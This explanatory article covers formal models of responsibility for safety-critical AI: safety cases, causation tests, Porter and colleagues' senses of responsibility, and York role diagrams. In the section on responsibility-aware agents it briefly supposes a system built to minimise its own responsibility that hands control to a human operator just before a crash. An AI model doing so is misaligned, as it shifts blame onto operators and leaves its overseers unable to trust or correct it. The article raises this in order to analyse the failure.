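# Formal models of responsibility for safety-critical AI systems

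## Safety-critical AI and the problem of locating responsibility

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can harm people or the environment. Examples include aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, as well as newer systems in which artificial intelligence does some or all of a job that a person used to do, such as driverless cars, self-piloted inspection drones and software that helps doctors make diagnoses. Many people and companies help build and run such a system. When it injures someone, it is often hard to say who is responsible, partly because the facts are complicated and partly because "responsible" has several meanings.

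Formal models of responsibility are tools for stating precisely who or what is responsible. They include diagrams of roles, mathematical definitions of causation and of shares of responsibility, and contracts between the parts of a system. Engineers can use them before release to check that somebody holds each safety duty, and investigators can use them after an accident.

### What is different about a learned component

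A component is a part of the system with its own function, such as a brake or a pedestrian detector. Programmers of conventional components work from a specification. If a brake controller acts too late, an engineer can check the code and the specification and find the mistake in one or the other. Developers of a learned component instead collect examples, such as street photographs with every road sign outlined and labeled, and run a training procedure that adjusts the component's internal numbers until its output mostly matches the labels. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes representative data sets as taking the place of the detailed specification.

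The requirement at the start of this process is usually vague. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "recognise road signs on UK roads in typical weather and light conditions". Nobody can turn "typical" into a complete list of cases to train on and test. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) uses "under-specificity" for this gap between what people want from the AI and the specifications developers work from. The finished model is also opaque, so an engineer cannot read through it to find the cases it handles badly.

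The errors of a safety-critical AI system are expressed as rates. Paterson and colleagues derive an example requirement for a stop-sign detector in a self-driving car. The detector must find any stop sign on the car's planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the video frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. If the car travels at 50 km/h and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the car covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds and the camera records about 173 frames, of which the detector may miss eight. A missed frame therefore doesn't prove that anyone did anything wrong. The measured rate also depends on how a tester counts frames. If she pools the frames of all signs, a detector that never sees one sign in twenty can still score 95%.

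A related requirement limits false alarms to less than 1% per frame. At the same frame rate, that still allows the system to detect a nonexistent stop sign every three or four seconds, so somebody has to design the planner (the component that decides what the car does) to ignore a sign that appears in only one frame.

Rates like these hold for the conditions in which they were measured. Engineers call the range of conditions a system is meant to handle its operational design domain, and this range is large even for recognizing a stop sign. Paterson and colleagues list six features that could matter, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels, which already gives 1,728 combinations. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a research detector on a public collection of driving images. It found 16,101 of 24,650 people (65%) overall, but only 5 of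 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 people are less than a thousandth of the total, so they barely affect the overall rate, and they are also too few to establish the true rate in those conditions.

Conditions also change after release. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats a changing environment as normal over a system's working life. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) add that traditional safety assessment relies on design documents or code, so it is poorly suited to components that fail when live data drift from the training data.

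### The actors

An actor is a person, an institution or an AI-based system to which someone ascribes responsibility of some kind. The human and institutional ones form a long chain:

- Data suppliers gather and label the training examples, which may be anonymised health records or public image collections.
- Suppliers of tools and services provide programming libraries, simulators and cloud computing.
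- Model developers train the component and should document its capabilities, limits and versions.
- Hardware manufacturers deal with mechanical and electrical hazards.
- Integrators put the components together and should test the interfaces and operating limits.
- Safety engineers and independent assessors examine whether the whole is safe enough.
- Operators, from a company running a fleet to the person at the wheel, maintain safeguards and step in when necessary.
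- Maintenance providers keep track of updates and changed settings.
- Regulators set rules and may approve or refuse the system.

*Physical AI* (2026) lists several of these duties and says that they support accountability but do not settle who is legally liable. The list here is a simplification. Ryan and colleagues consider it infeasible to record and link every decision that could affect safety, and propose modelling only the key relationships.

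### The safety case

Regulators of dangerous industries once relied mainly on detailed rules, and a company could claim safety by obeying them. According to Kelly's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (2003), new standards introduced after disasters such as those on the Piper Alpha oil platform and at Clapham on the British railways put the burden back on developers and operators, who now had to argue in a safety case that their systems were acceptably safe. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system "is safe for a given application in a given environment". Kelly had reviewed safety cases that contained hundreds of pages of failure tables but hardly explained what the tables were meant to prove. A safety case needs both the evidence and an argument that explains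 how it supports the claim of safety.

Many engineers draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains the standard, SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A much reduced case for the stop-sign detector would have these elements:

| GSN element | Symbol | Content for the stop-sign detector |
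|---|---|---|
| Goal (the main claim) | Rectangle | The detector meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| Context | Rounded box | A description of the roads, speeds and weather |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | The safety analysis of the whole car found the right requirements for the detector |
| Strategy (the reasoning step) | Parallelogram | Argue over each requirement in turn |
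| Supporting goal | Rectangle | The detector finds stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
| Solution (the evidence) | Circle | Results of tests on images that the developers kept out of training |

Solid-headed arrows run from a claim down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows attach context and assumptions. Loops are forbidden because a claim must not end up supporting itself.

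If the analysts of the whole car underestimated braking distance on wet roads, 80 metres is too short, and the car can run through the junction even though the detector team meets its requirement perfectly. The team's safety case would still be sound given its assumptions. The mistake would be the analysts', in an assumption that the team recorded in an oval but had no means of checking.

SCSC acknowledges that a GSN diagram documents an argument but does not establish that the argument is true. Real cases are also larger than this. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, for a machine-learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator. They kept the system's operating conditions to a minimum and still needed 34 items of evidence.

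Every safety case leaves open the possibility of harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and residual risk as the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a system can be safe in this sense and still kill someone. What counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society.

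Ryan and colleagues infer that it may be unfair to hold a developer responsible for an accident if the developer exercised due diligence in reducing the risk. This is fairly persuasive for conventional software, because established standards define what diligence requires. Engineers have not agreed on such standards for learned components, as Ryan and colleagues point out, so it is harder to test a developer's claim of diligence for these components, where developers will most want to make it.

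### Gaps, many hands and liability sinks

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, whose behaviour neither designers nor operators can fully foresee. Some philosophers think such gaps can be beneficial because they spare individuals unfair blame and relieve people of hard decisions. In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues oppose leaving the gaps alone. They argue that unclear responsibilities expose people to unfair blame and make it harder to learn from mistakes.

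The problem of many hands, which Dennis Thompson described in 1980, is older than the responsibility gap and is not specific to AI. So many people contribute to a large organisation's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to determine who is responsible for the outcome, and some escape blame they deserve while others take blame they do not. Unlike a responsibility gap, where there seems to be no suitable candidate for responsibility, this problem involves too many candidates, each with a small part in the outcome.

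A liability sink is a person, usually the operator, who absorbs liability for faults that others introduced. A doctor may be held liable for following a faulty recommendation from diagnostic software or for overriding a correct one. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), designers too often leave difficult decisions to operators, which later lets the designers blame a bad result on misuse. The ISO/IEC guide's ranking of protective measures counts against this practice. It puts safer design first, guards and protective devices next, and information for users last, never as a substitute for the others. Responsibility gaps and liability sinks can occur in the same accident, because the operator can still be blamed when investigators cannot attribute the harm to any developer.

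### Looking forward and looking back

Forward-looking responsibility concerns who must do what. For example, the data supplier must deliver enough images taken in fog, and the integrator must test the brakes with the detector connected. Backward-looking responsibility concerns who answers for what has happened. Ryan and colleagues observe that philosophers and lawyers have mostly studied the backward-looking kind, while safety engineers also need the forward-looking kind because their work is to prevent harm. Backward-looking responsibility does not follow automatically from forward-looking responsibility. After a crash, an integrator may have run every required test and still owe the victims an explanation, and an engineer whose code contributed to the crash may have had no duty to foresee it.

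Before a system is released, its safety case sets out the risks and who must deal with them. After an accident, lawyers can use the same document to find where the risk was missed and whether anyone failed to do their job. Ryan and colleagues present this mainly as protection for diligent engineers, who can show what they did. But it would also count against careless ones, which is hard to reconcile with what safety specialists call a just culture, in which staff report errors without fear of blame. People may write down less if they expect a court to read it.

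### Three families of model, and what "formal" means in each

Role diagrams start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", which Porter, Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use to separate who is responsible, in which sense and for what. Ryan and colleagues sort occurrences into decisions, actions and omissions. They give people, institutions and AI systems a symbol each and label the lines between actors and occurrences with the type of responsibility. The RACI table, a simpler model familiar from project management and described in *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025), lists stakeholders across the top and scenarios down the side, with a letter in each cell for responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. These models are formal in that they have fixed symbols and rules for connecting them, but they don't compute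 anything. An analyst has to search the diagram for duties assigned to no one, and two analysts may draw the same system differently.

Some formal models calculate responsibility from mathematical definitions of causation and shares. They usually rely on a structural causal model, a set of variables and equations that states how each variable depends on others, so that "what if" questions have computable answers. Suppose a car brakes if either its camera or its radar detects a pedestrian, but both miss her and the car hits her. The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on that factor. Here k is 0 for each sensor, because a detection by either one would have prevented the collision, so each gets a degree of 1. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory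 that divides a total by average marginal contribution, gives each sensor one half. These models are formal in the sense that everyone who starts from the same equations and definition gets the same number, but the facts of the crash don't determine which definition to use.

An assume-guarantee contract applies the idea of a supplier's promise to software and hardware components. It states that a component will behave in a certain way as long as certain conditions hold. For example, if the camera delivers clear frames and the car keeps below 50 km/h, the detector finds stop signs at the required rate. Such contracts are formal in that both the conditions and the guarantee must be exact enough for a proof or a statistical test. If the detector misses a sign, the contract helps investigators decide where to look. If mud covered the lens, the condition failed, and they look at whoever had to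 keep the lens clean. If the lens was clean, they look at the detector, but one missed frame cannot breach a guarantee about rates, so they need enough records from similar conditions to estimate the rate. Proofs also have a weakness, which *Unsafe at any AUC* stresses: every formal verification depends on strong assumptions. Herd and colleagues write a separate guarantee for each combination of conditions, as a probability with an explicit measure of uncertainty. In principle, the detector's guarantee could then serve as evidence for the planner's assumptions, but they tested only single components and left linking contracts to future work.

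## Four senses of responsibility and who can bear them

Two people can agree on all the facts of an accident and still disagree about whether "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", because they have different occurrences or senses of "responsible" in mind. The final version of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter et al., 2025) lists the possible meanings of the sentence and gives conditions for checking them.

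### Hart's sea captain

In 1968 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated the meanings of "responsible" with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. Deborah Johnson reprints the story in her encyclopedia article *Responsibility*. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew (role-responsibility). He was also responsible for the loss of the ship (causal responsibility), although he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. His doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane (capacity-responsibility). Courts found him criminally responsible for his negligence and legally responsible for the loss of life and property (liability). Hart also called him morally responsible for the deaths.

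Porter and colleagues keep causal responsibility, role-responsibility and liability. They leave out capacity because they assume the people in their examples have it. They make moral responsibility a fourth sense and, following the philosopher Gary Watson, divide it into attributability and accountability.

| Sense | Meaning | What must hold | Who can bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | A is a cause of O | A is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for O | Any actor, and also events such as storms |
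| Role-responsibility | A has tasks, moral duties or legal duties | The role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable and free of conflicts | People and institutions; AI systems have tasks only |
| Liability (here for negligence) | A is subject to a legal sanction for O | A owed a duty of care and breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is within the scope of the duty | People and institutions |
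| Moral attributability | A is an author of O | A was a cause of O, could practically have chosen not to be, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences | People and institutions |
| Moral accountability | A deserves blame for O | O is attributable to A, and A fell short of a moral duty or a general standard of care | People and institutions |

Besides the three kinds of actor (people, institutions and AI systems), there are seven kinds of occurrence. Three are the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions, three are the corresponding outputs of AI systems, and the last is consequences, such as a collision or an injury. Porter and colleagues mark the AI occurrences with an asterisk so that readers don't mistake a classifier's "decision" for a person's choice.

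### What each sense requires

An actor is causally responsible for an occurrence if it was a cause, even a minor one. Lawyers usually check this with the but-for test, by asking whether the harm would have happened without the act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a well-known case in which this test gives the wrong answer. An arsonist drops a match in a forest, lightning also strikes, and either is enough to start a fire. Because the forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, the test counts neither as a cause.

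Porter and colleagues use the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions, all actually present, that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. Lightning, dry wood and oxygen were enough for a fire, but dry wood and oxygen alone were not, so the lightning was a cause. Replacing the lightning with the match shows that the match was a cause too. Richard Wright proposed the test in 1985, and *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it to earlier work by Hart, Tony Honoré and J.L. Mackie. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, trace it further back to John Stuart Mill, and treat the but-for test as a special case that works when only one sufficient set is present.

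Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called Wright's analysis the most successful and influential recent work on the subject. Its weak point is the word "sufficient". Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's throw was accurate and would have broken the bottle, so a careless analyst could count it as part of a sufficient set and call it a cause. The remedy is to require that every step of the causal process took place. Billy's rock never struck an intact bottle, so his set was incomplete. Applying this requirement rigorously takes mathematics, and Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, combined a formal version of the test with a requirement that the cause make a difference. Porter and colleagues add that the NESS test may need supplementing when two events share a cause. If a power cut blanks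 an operator's screen and also stops a pump, the blank screen can look like the cause of the pump's failure.

Role-responsibility can come from a badly designed role, so Porter and colleagues offer criteria for judging whether a role is fair. The role should be clearly described and suit the context, with effort in proportion to the risk. The actor must be able to carry it out with the support available, which rules out expecting the driver of an automated car to take over instantly. The role also shouldn't conflict with the actor's other duties, as when a manager tells an engineer to deliver on a date that leaves no time to make the product safe.

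Liability depends on the branch of law. The table gives the elements of negligence, the main ground for accident claims in common-law countries such as England and the United States. Criminal liability generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness, though some regulatory offences require only the act. Wright and Puppe complain that lawyers have long used "cause" both for the factual question of what produced the harm and for the separate question of how far a wrongdoer should have to pay for it. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, now calls the first "factual causation" and the second "scope of liability".

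In Porter and colleagues' scheme, some senses are necessary for others:

- Causal responsibility is necessary for liability and for attributability.
- A legal duty is necessary for liability.
- Attributability is necessary for accountability, and so is a moral duty or standard that the actor failed to meet.

None of these is sufficient. This matters for accident investigation, where people often hear the word "cause" as an accusation. NHS England's 2022 guidance tells investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word. Porter and colleagues think this worry is exaggerated, since finding that a nurse's action was a cause leaves open whether she breached a duty or had any choice. But her colleagues and newspapers may not respect that distinction.

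Liability for negligence requires causation, but liability in general does not. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongdoing without having caused the harm, a rule that Porter and colleagues mention but leave out of their conditions. Wright and Puppe give a rarer exception, involving the harmful drug DES. Many companies had sold it, and victims couldn't prove whose pills their mothers had taken, so in 1989 a New York court made the companies pay according to their market share. A company couldn't avoid liability by proving that it hadn't caused a particular victim's injury.

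### Attributability, accountability and answerability

When someone does harm deliberately and for a good reason, the harm is attributable to them, but they aren't accountable for it. Suppose an operator runs a cargo ship aground to avoid hitting a ferry. The damage to the ship is attributable to her because she foresaw and chose it, but she isn't accountable for it in the sense of deserving blame, because she met every reasonable standard of care.

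She is still answerable. A person is answerable when others can properly ask her to justify what was done, whether or not blame follows. The owner may ask why she grounded the ship, and she has a good reply. Porter and colleagues tie answerability to attributability, since it is reasonable to ask someone to explain an occurrence if it was an exercise of their voluntary agency.

In *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, Gardner (2008) argues that Hart concentrated too much on blame. He thinks the most basic kind of responsibility is answerability, the ability to give an account of oneself by offering justifications or excuses, including bad ones. Answerability in this sense also covers cases that attributability excludes. Porter and colleagues hold that a person who could not have acted otherwise fails the control condition, which ends the inquiry into her moral responsibility for that occurrence.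 Gardner thinks she may still have to answer for not preventing a harm, even if she had no means of preventing it, and can then reply "I couldn't".

### A collision between two ships

Porter and colleagues test their scheme on a fictitious accident. An operator in a control centre on shore is steering a crewless cargo ship between two ports. She sees that it will hit a crewed ship unless it changes course, but the connection fails before she can act. The cargo ship detects the loss and switches to autonomous operation, which leaves its AI-based collision-avoidance system in control.

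This system combines data from cameras, laser sensors, radar and echo-sounders. It is raining heavily, and a thick layer of salt covers the camera lenses because nobody has maintained them properly. The developers trained the neural network to classify obstacles with one of its sources impaired, but not for images this bad, in which the other ship may also be at an unusual angle or half hidden by a wave. The network fails to classify the other ship in time, so the system doesn't change course. The people on the other ship expect the system to follow the international collision rules. Their tracking equipment shows its position and speed but not what it will do next, and by the time they realise that it won't turn, they can't get out of the way and several of them die.

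The analysis starts with causes. The lost connection, the dirty lenses, the network's failure and the manufacturer's earlier decision that the system was safe to install all belong to a set of conditions that was sufficient for the collision. In Porter and colleagues' story, the ships would have missed each other if any one of these had been absent, so the but-for test would also count each as a cause. A small change to the story shows why they prefer the NESS test. If the salt alone would have defeated the network, and the wave alone would have done so too, the owner could truthfully say that cleaning the lenses would have made no difference. The neglected cleaning would then fail the but-for test, but the NESS test would still count it as a cause, because the salt was a necessary element of a set that was sufficient without the wave.

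Adding roles shows who was supposed to prevent each of these failures. Porter and colleagues assume that the communications provider, the operator, the shipowner, the ship's manufacturer, the camera manufacturer and the company that developed the collision-avoidance system all had legal duties. The system had only the task of classifying obstacles and finding a safe course. The manufacturer's role is the hardest to state, and it is poorly defined by the paper's own criterion of clarity. The manufacturer had to make the system as safe as possible, but every such system will misclassify something, and Porter and colleagues leave open how to tell when the manufacturer had done enough.

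Establishing liability means going through the elements of negligence for each of these actors, including whether the owner inspected the cameras, whether the manufacturer explained how to maintain them, and whether the camera company allowed for salt water. Lawyers may find it extremely difficult to trace the network's failure to a breach by a particular person or company, so the bereaved families may prefer to sue over the cameras, where a breach is much easier to prove. Porter and colleagues assume that a product liability claim against the ship's manufacturer succeeds and mark the other claims as possible. They also mention criminal charges, from manslaughter to offences under British shipping law. Some of these fit their scheme badly, because it treats liability as liability for a harmful consequence, but an owner can commit an offence by having a dangerously unsafe ship even if it never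 causes harm.

The last sense is moral responsibility. The operator sent no command to change course, and this omission was one of the causes of the collision. But she could not have sent one because the connection was down, so she fails the control condition and the omission is not attributable to her.

Porter and colleagues then ask what else she could have done, and add her not raising an alarm to the analysis as a new occurrence. If she could still have warned the crewed ship, she had control over that omission, and she knew about the danger because she had already seen the two ships converging. It is therefore fair to ask her why she gave no warning. Gardner has a similar example of a man who is pushed and knocks someone else over. He needn't answer for falling, but he may have to answer for not shouting a warning as he fell. Whether the operator deserves blame depends on further facts,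 such as whether she had only seconds to act, or whether her training gave her good reason to expect the ship to avoid the collision by itself.

The conditions only help with occurrences already on the list. The alarm appears in none of the earlier steps, so someone had to think of it. An analyst who stopped at the lost connection would have cleared the operator completely.

The shipowner's case raises a problem with the knowledge condition. Porter and colleagues word it to require that the actor was not acting in ignorance and could have foreseen the consequences. An owner who never thought about the cameras could have foreseen the danger but was ignorant of it, so the condition, taken literally, excuses him. They can't intend that, since carelessness often consists in not thinking. Hart dealt with such cases by appealing to capacity, holding people responsible if they could have taken care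 and didn't. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, objects that this doesn't explain why negligence reflects badly on a person. For the owner, at least, a fairly simple explanation is that he accepted a role that included thinking about the cameras.

### Can an AI system have duties?

Throughout the example, the collision-avoidance system has tasks but no duties, and it can't be liable or morally responsible. Porter and colleagues assume this at the outset, for two reasons. The legal reason is that no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons. Legislatures could change this, as they did when they made companies legal persons.

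AI systems can't bear moral responsibility because they do not act voluntarily. In the paper's words, "they cannot choose not to act as they do". Other philosophers argue instead that AI systems lack consciousness or understanding. Companies aren't conscious either, but Porter and colleagues say that a company's moral agency ultimately reduces to that of its members, who do act voluntarily.

This reason needs more explanation than they give it. Software that plans a ship's route compares several courses and outputs the one with the best score, which is choosing in a weak sense. But if real choice has to be free of prior causes, people may not choose either. Gardner's account offers a middle position by distinguishing two ways to explain what someone did. One cites the reasons that guided them, and the other cites causes that merely acted on them, as when the wind blows a person sideways.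 Only the second kind explains why the crewless ship kept its course, since salt degraded its images and it classified nothing in time. The case is less clear for AI agents that pursue goals over long periods and write justifications when asked, because we would have to know whether the reasons they write down produced their behaviour.

In *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientists Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022) call for AI systems that can work out who is responsible for what, including the systems themselves, and take the answer into account when they act. They use a weaker test of control than Porter and colleagues do. It requires only that the agent had another option, so a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian when it could have swerved around her "can be seen as responsible". Porter and colleagues would reply that the car did not choose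 voluntarily between hitting her and swerving, and much of the disagreement is about whether control requires a voluntary choice.

An invented example shows how a "responsibility-aware" car would work. Suppose that overtaking saves time worth 5 points but carries a 1% chance of an injury for which the car would be fully responsible and lose 1,000 points. The expected value of overtaking is 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5, so the car does not overtake. This is a sensible way to make a car more cautious, and Yazdanpanah and colleagues expect that effect. But losing points is not a hardship for the car as a fine is for a driver. People choose the figure of 1,000, and the developers have the duty to choose it well.

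The method can also go wrong. If a rule for sharing responsibility assigned the car only a third of it, the expected cost would fall to about 3.3 points and the car would overtake, although the injury would be just as likely and just as bad. A system designed to minimise its own responsibility might likewise hand control to a human operator moments before a crash. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) partly addresses this by having an agent anticipate the responsibility of others as well as its own, so that it avoids exposing them to blame. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur. None of this requires a machine to have obligations to anyone. Yazdanpanah and colleagues write that any agent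 with some autonomy should take a degree of liability when shared control fails, but add that they are not proposing to treat an artefact as liable.

Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein (2024), in *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, go further and argue that an AI system that takes over a task can also take over part of the responsibility. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that responsibility is a role society assigns to encourage good behaviour, so it doesn't depend on free will. To make the system fit for this role, they propose training it under ethical constraints and having a second, transparent program check each decision against explicit rules before the system acts.

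The checking program could be useful, but it would not have saved the crewless ship if it relied on the same failed classification, because it would have had no other ship to apply the collision rules to. The argument from Dennett is also weaker for machines than for people. Holding people responsible changes their behaviour because they care about blame and punishment. A neural network's behaviour changes when engineers retrain it, so if the aim is better behaviour in future, the pressure has to fall on the engineers. Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues accept much of this. They say that blaming machines is useless and that ultimate responsibility stays with the humans who assign and monitor the roles. *Should AI and Humans Share Responsibility?*, a summary of the research by their university, Mälardalen University, states that "AI responsibility" here means responsibility for tasks, not moral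 or legal responsibility. On that reading, the proposal is compatible with Porter and colleagues' table, which already gives AI systems tasks.

The choice of words still has practical effects. Porter and colleagues warn that companies can play down their own responsibility by talking about transferring it to AI. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing tasks to AI agents, defines delegation as including the transfer of responsibility and accountability, but it describes current agents as severely lacking the capacity for moral decisions. If a shipowner delegates lookout duty to software on those terms, then on Porter and colleagues' view the owner has transferred only the task and still has the duty to keep a proper lookout. The owner must now also make sure that the software can detect what a human lookout would see.

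## Role diagrams and how they are searched for missing duties

The main use of a role diagram is to find duties that nobody has. Researchers at the University of St Andrews drew one for the flood evacuation plan of Carlisle, a city in northern England. It had a box for collecting information about evacuees, but the researchers couldn't connect the box to anyone because the plan didn't say whether the police, the district council or someone else should do this. *Responsibility Modelling for Resilience* (Baxter and Sommerville, 2011) explains that this can happen when several organisations work together, because each knows about the duty but assumes another has it.

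Sommerville's earlier *Models for Responsibility Assignment* lists six things that can go wrong with a duty. Nobody may have it, two people may both think they have it, or the person who has it may not have been told. That person may also lack the skill or resources to carry it out, have too many other duties, or have no substitute when away. Baxter and Sommerville added conflicts between duties, as when one person must both deliver a project on time and check its technical quality. Sommerville also distinguished responsibility for doing a task from responsibility for taking the blame if it fails. He called the first "causal responsibility", although it is closer to what Hart called role-responsibility.

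Russell Lock and colleagues published a notation based on these ideas in 2009, for tasks people carry out during operations such as firefighting. Ryan and colleagues, at the University of York, adapted it to AI by adding AI systems, their developers, regulators, and the different senses of responsibility.

### The York notation

A York diagram has a symbol for each kind of actor and a rectangle for each occurrence, such as "training and assurance of AI". It uses the flow-chart symbol for a document to show resources, which are things that actors produce or use, such as a data set or a warning. An actor labelled "1..N" stands for many unnamed people in the same role.

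Four kinds of line connect these elements:

- "Responsible for" joins an actor to an occurrence and carries the type of responsibility, which at first is a task, a moral obligation or a legal duty.
- "Uses" joins an actor to a resource or occurrence that somebody else provides.
- "Subordinate to" marks a difference in power, for example between a company and its regulator.
- "Association" covers any other connection, such as the one between a task and the resource that comes out of it.

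Resources are important in this notation because they connect actors who never deal with each other. If a developer trains a model on records that clinic staff typed in years before, the diagram has a line from the staff to the records and another from the records to the developer.

Ryan and colleagues want a team of specialists, such as clinicians, machine-learning engineers, safety experts and lawyers, to draw the diagram. The team starts with the system in use and lists the main actors, information, tasks and legal duties. It then works backwards to the development roles and resources behind them, labels the relationships and arranges everything into an initial model, which represents the plan.

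Next, the team looks for ways the plan could fail by going through the occurrences and resources with a list of guidewords, which are short prompts for imagining failures. Safety engineers already use guidewords in hazard and operability studies (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, where "too much" might mean an excess of a chemical in a tank. Ryan and colleagues offer seven guidewords for occurrences. Some of the examples in this table come from their work, and others are invented.

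| Guideword | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | The actor does only part of what the task requires | Clinic staff leave gaps in patient records |
| Misassigned | The task doesn't suit the actor who has it | A receptionist has to judge whether the records are good enough to train an AI system |
| Overloaded | The actor has too many tasks, or the tasks are too burdensome | A doctor has to check every prediction during a short consultation |
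| Duplicated or conflicting | Two actors do the same or similar things, perhaps with different results | The doctor and the software disagree about a patient's risk |
| Missing | Nobody does it | Nobody tests the programming libraries that the developer uses |
| Early, late or out of order | The timing causes a problem | A car's warning about a pedestrian comes too late for the driver to brake |
| Incorrect | The actor does it wrongly in some other way | The doctor prescribes the wrong treatment |

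For each failure, the team considers how it could affect safety and whether adding a task or reassigning an existing one would reduce the risk. The team also draws an analysed model, which is a copy of the diagram with the guideword written beside the failed occurrence and new labels on the "responsible for" lines. The team may draw several analysed models because different failures, for example a late warning and a missing warning, may have different consequences.

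Ryan and colleagues illustrate the new labels with a test car that has a pedestrian detector and a safety driver. In the initial model, the detector's task is to monitor for pedestrians, and the driver's is to intervene, using the detector's warning. Suppose the warning comes late, the driver brakes late and the car hits someone. The detector's label changes from task to causal responsibility, the only kind Ryan and colleagues allow an AI system to have after a failure. The driver's label changes from task to moral responsibility, in the sense of answerability, because others can properly ask her why she braked late. A person's or institution's label can also change to causal responsibility or liability, or stay the same if they did their job properly and someone else's failure caused the harm.

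The driver is now the only actor in the diagram who can answer for the collision, although the detector's late warning helped cause it. This gives the team a reason to add whoever designed, trained and approved the detector.

The first version of the method, in *What's my role?*, used Porter and colleagues' terms, attributability and accountability. The 2025 version, *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, replaced them with answerability, partly because Ryan and colleagues had found in discussions with practitioners that the older terms could sound too condemnatory. Both versions leave criteria for choosing between "causal" and "moral" to future research. A team could use the conditions of control and knowledge from *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, but would have to apply them separately from the diagram.

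### The diabetes risk predictor

The most detailed example is a program that Ryan and colleagues are developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. During a consultation, it uses the patient's recent test results to rate the risk of a complication, such as a heart attack, within the next six months as high or low. It is meant as a second opinion, and the clinician can overrule it.

*The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) describes the data and the dangers for a version of the program that predicts high blood pressure. If the program wrongly rates a patient as low risk, the patient may go without treatment and have a heart attack or stroke. If it wrongly rates a patient as high risk, the patient may take unnecessary drugs, whose side effects range from dizziness to severe swelling. The training data came from Connected Bradford, a database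 of real patient records in northern England. The data have over 42,000 rows, each for one patient visit, and over 14,000 kinds of clinical record, which the developers cut to the 20 most frequent related to the disease.

The initial model includes clinic staff who maintain the database, software suppliers who provide tools, and a developer who trains and tests the predictor. Britain's medicines regulator approves safety assessments of medical devices. NICE, another public body, writes the clinical guidelines that helped the developers decide what counts as high risk. The clinician's task is to decide on treatment, and the clinician also has a moral duty of care. The patient is also an actor, whose task is to answer the clinician's questions.

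Drawing this model exposed a missing duty. Ryan and colleagues' first version had a box for good practice in AI development, but they couldn't connect anyone to it because there was no established guidance for AI medical devices. In the 2025 version, they assume that the health regulator has the duty, and point to principles that the British, American and Canadian regulators developed together. This is reasonable, but the diagram doesn't oblige the regulator to do anything, so somebody should ask the regulator whether it accepts the duty.

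The team then applied guidewords to the database. Among records that included the patient's background, Ryan and colleagues found about 20 from patients with low deprivation for every one from a patient with high deprivation. About 15% of values were missing for the more deprived patients and about 5% for the less deprived. The sentence that gives these percentages is ambiguous about which group is which, but elsewhere in the paper they state that the more deprived patients have more missing values. The percentages probably cover a narrow selection of the data, since Ryan Conmy and colleagues report that over half of the values were typically missing for each kind of record. Possible reasons for the difference between the groups include trouble getting to appointments and different testing procedures at different clinics.

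The severity of a wrong prediction is the same for everyone, but the predictor is likely to make more of them for the more deprived patients, because it had less to learn from. The shortfall passes through four actors on its way to the patient:

| Actor | Occurrence | Failure | Responsibility after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic staff (1..N) | Maintaining the patient database | Partial | A gap, because nobody had the duty to collect data for training AI |
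| AI developer | Training and assurance of the AI | Insufficient | Answerable |
| Predictor | Summary of the prediction* | Opposite of the correct result | Causal only |
| Clinician | Decision and treatment | Incorrect | Answerable, and possibly liable |

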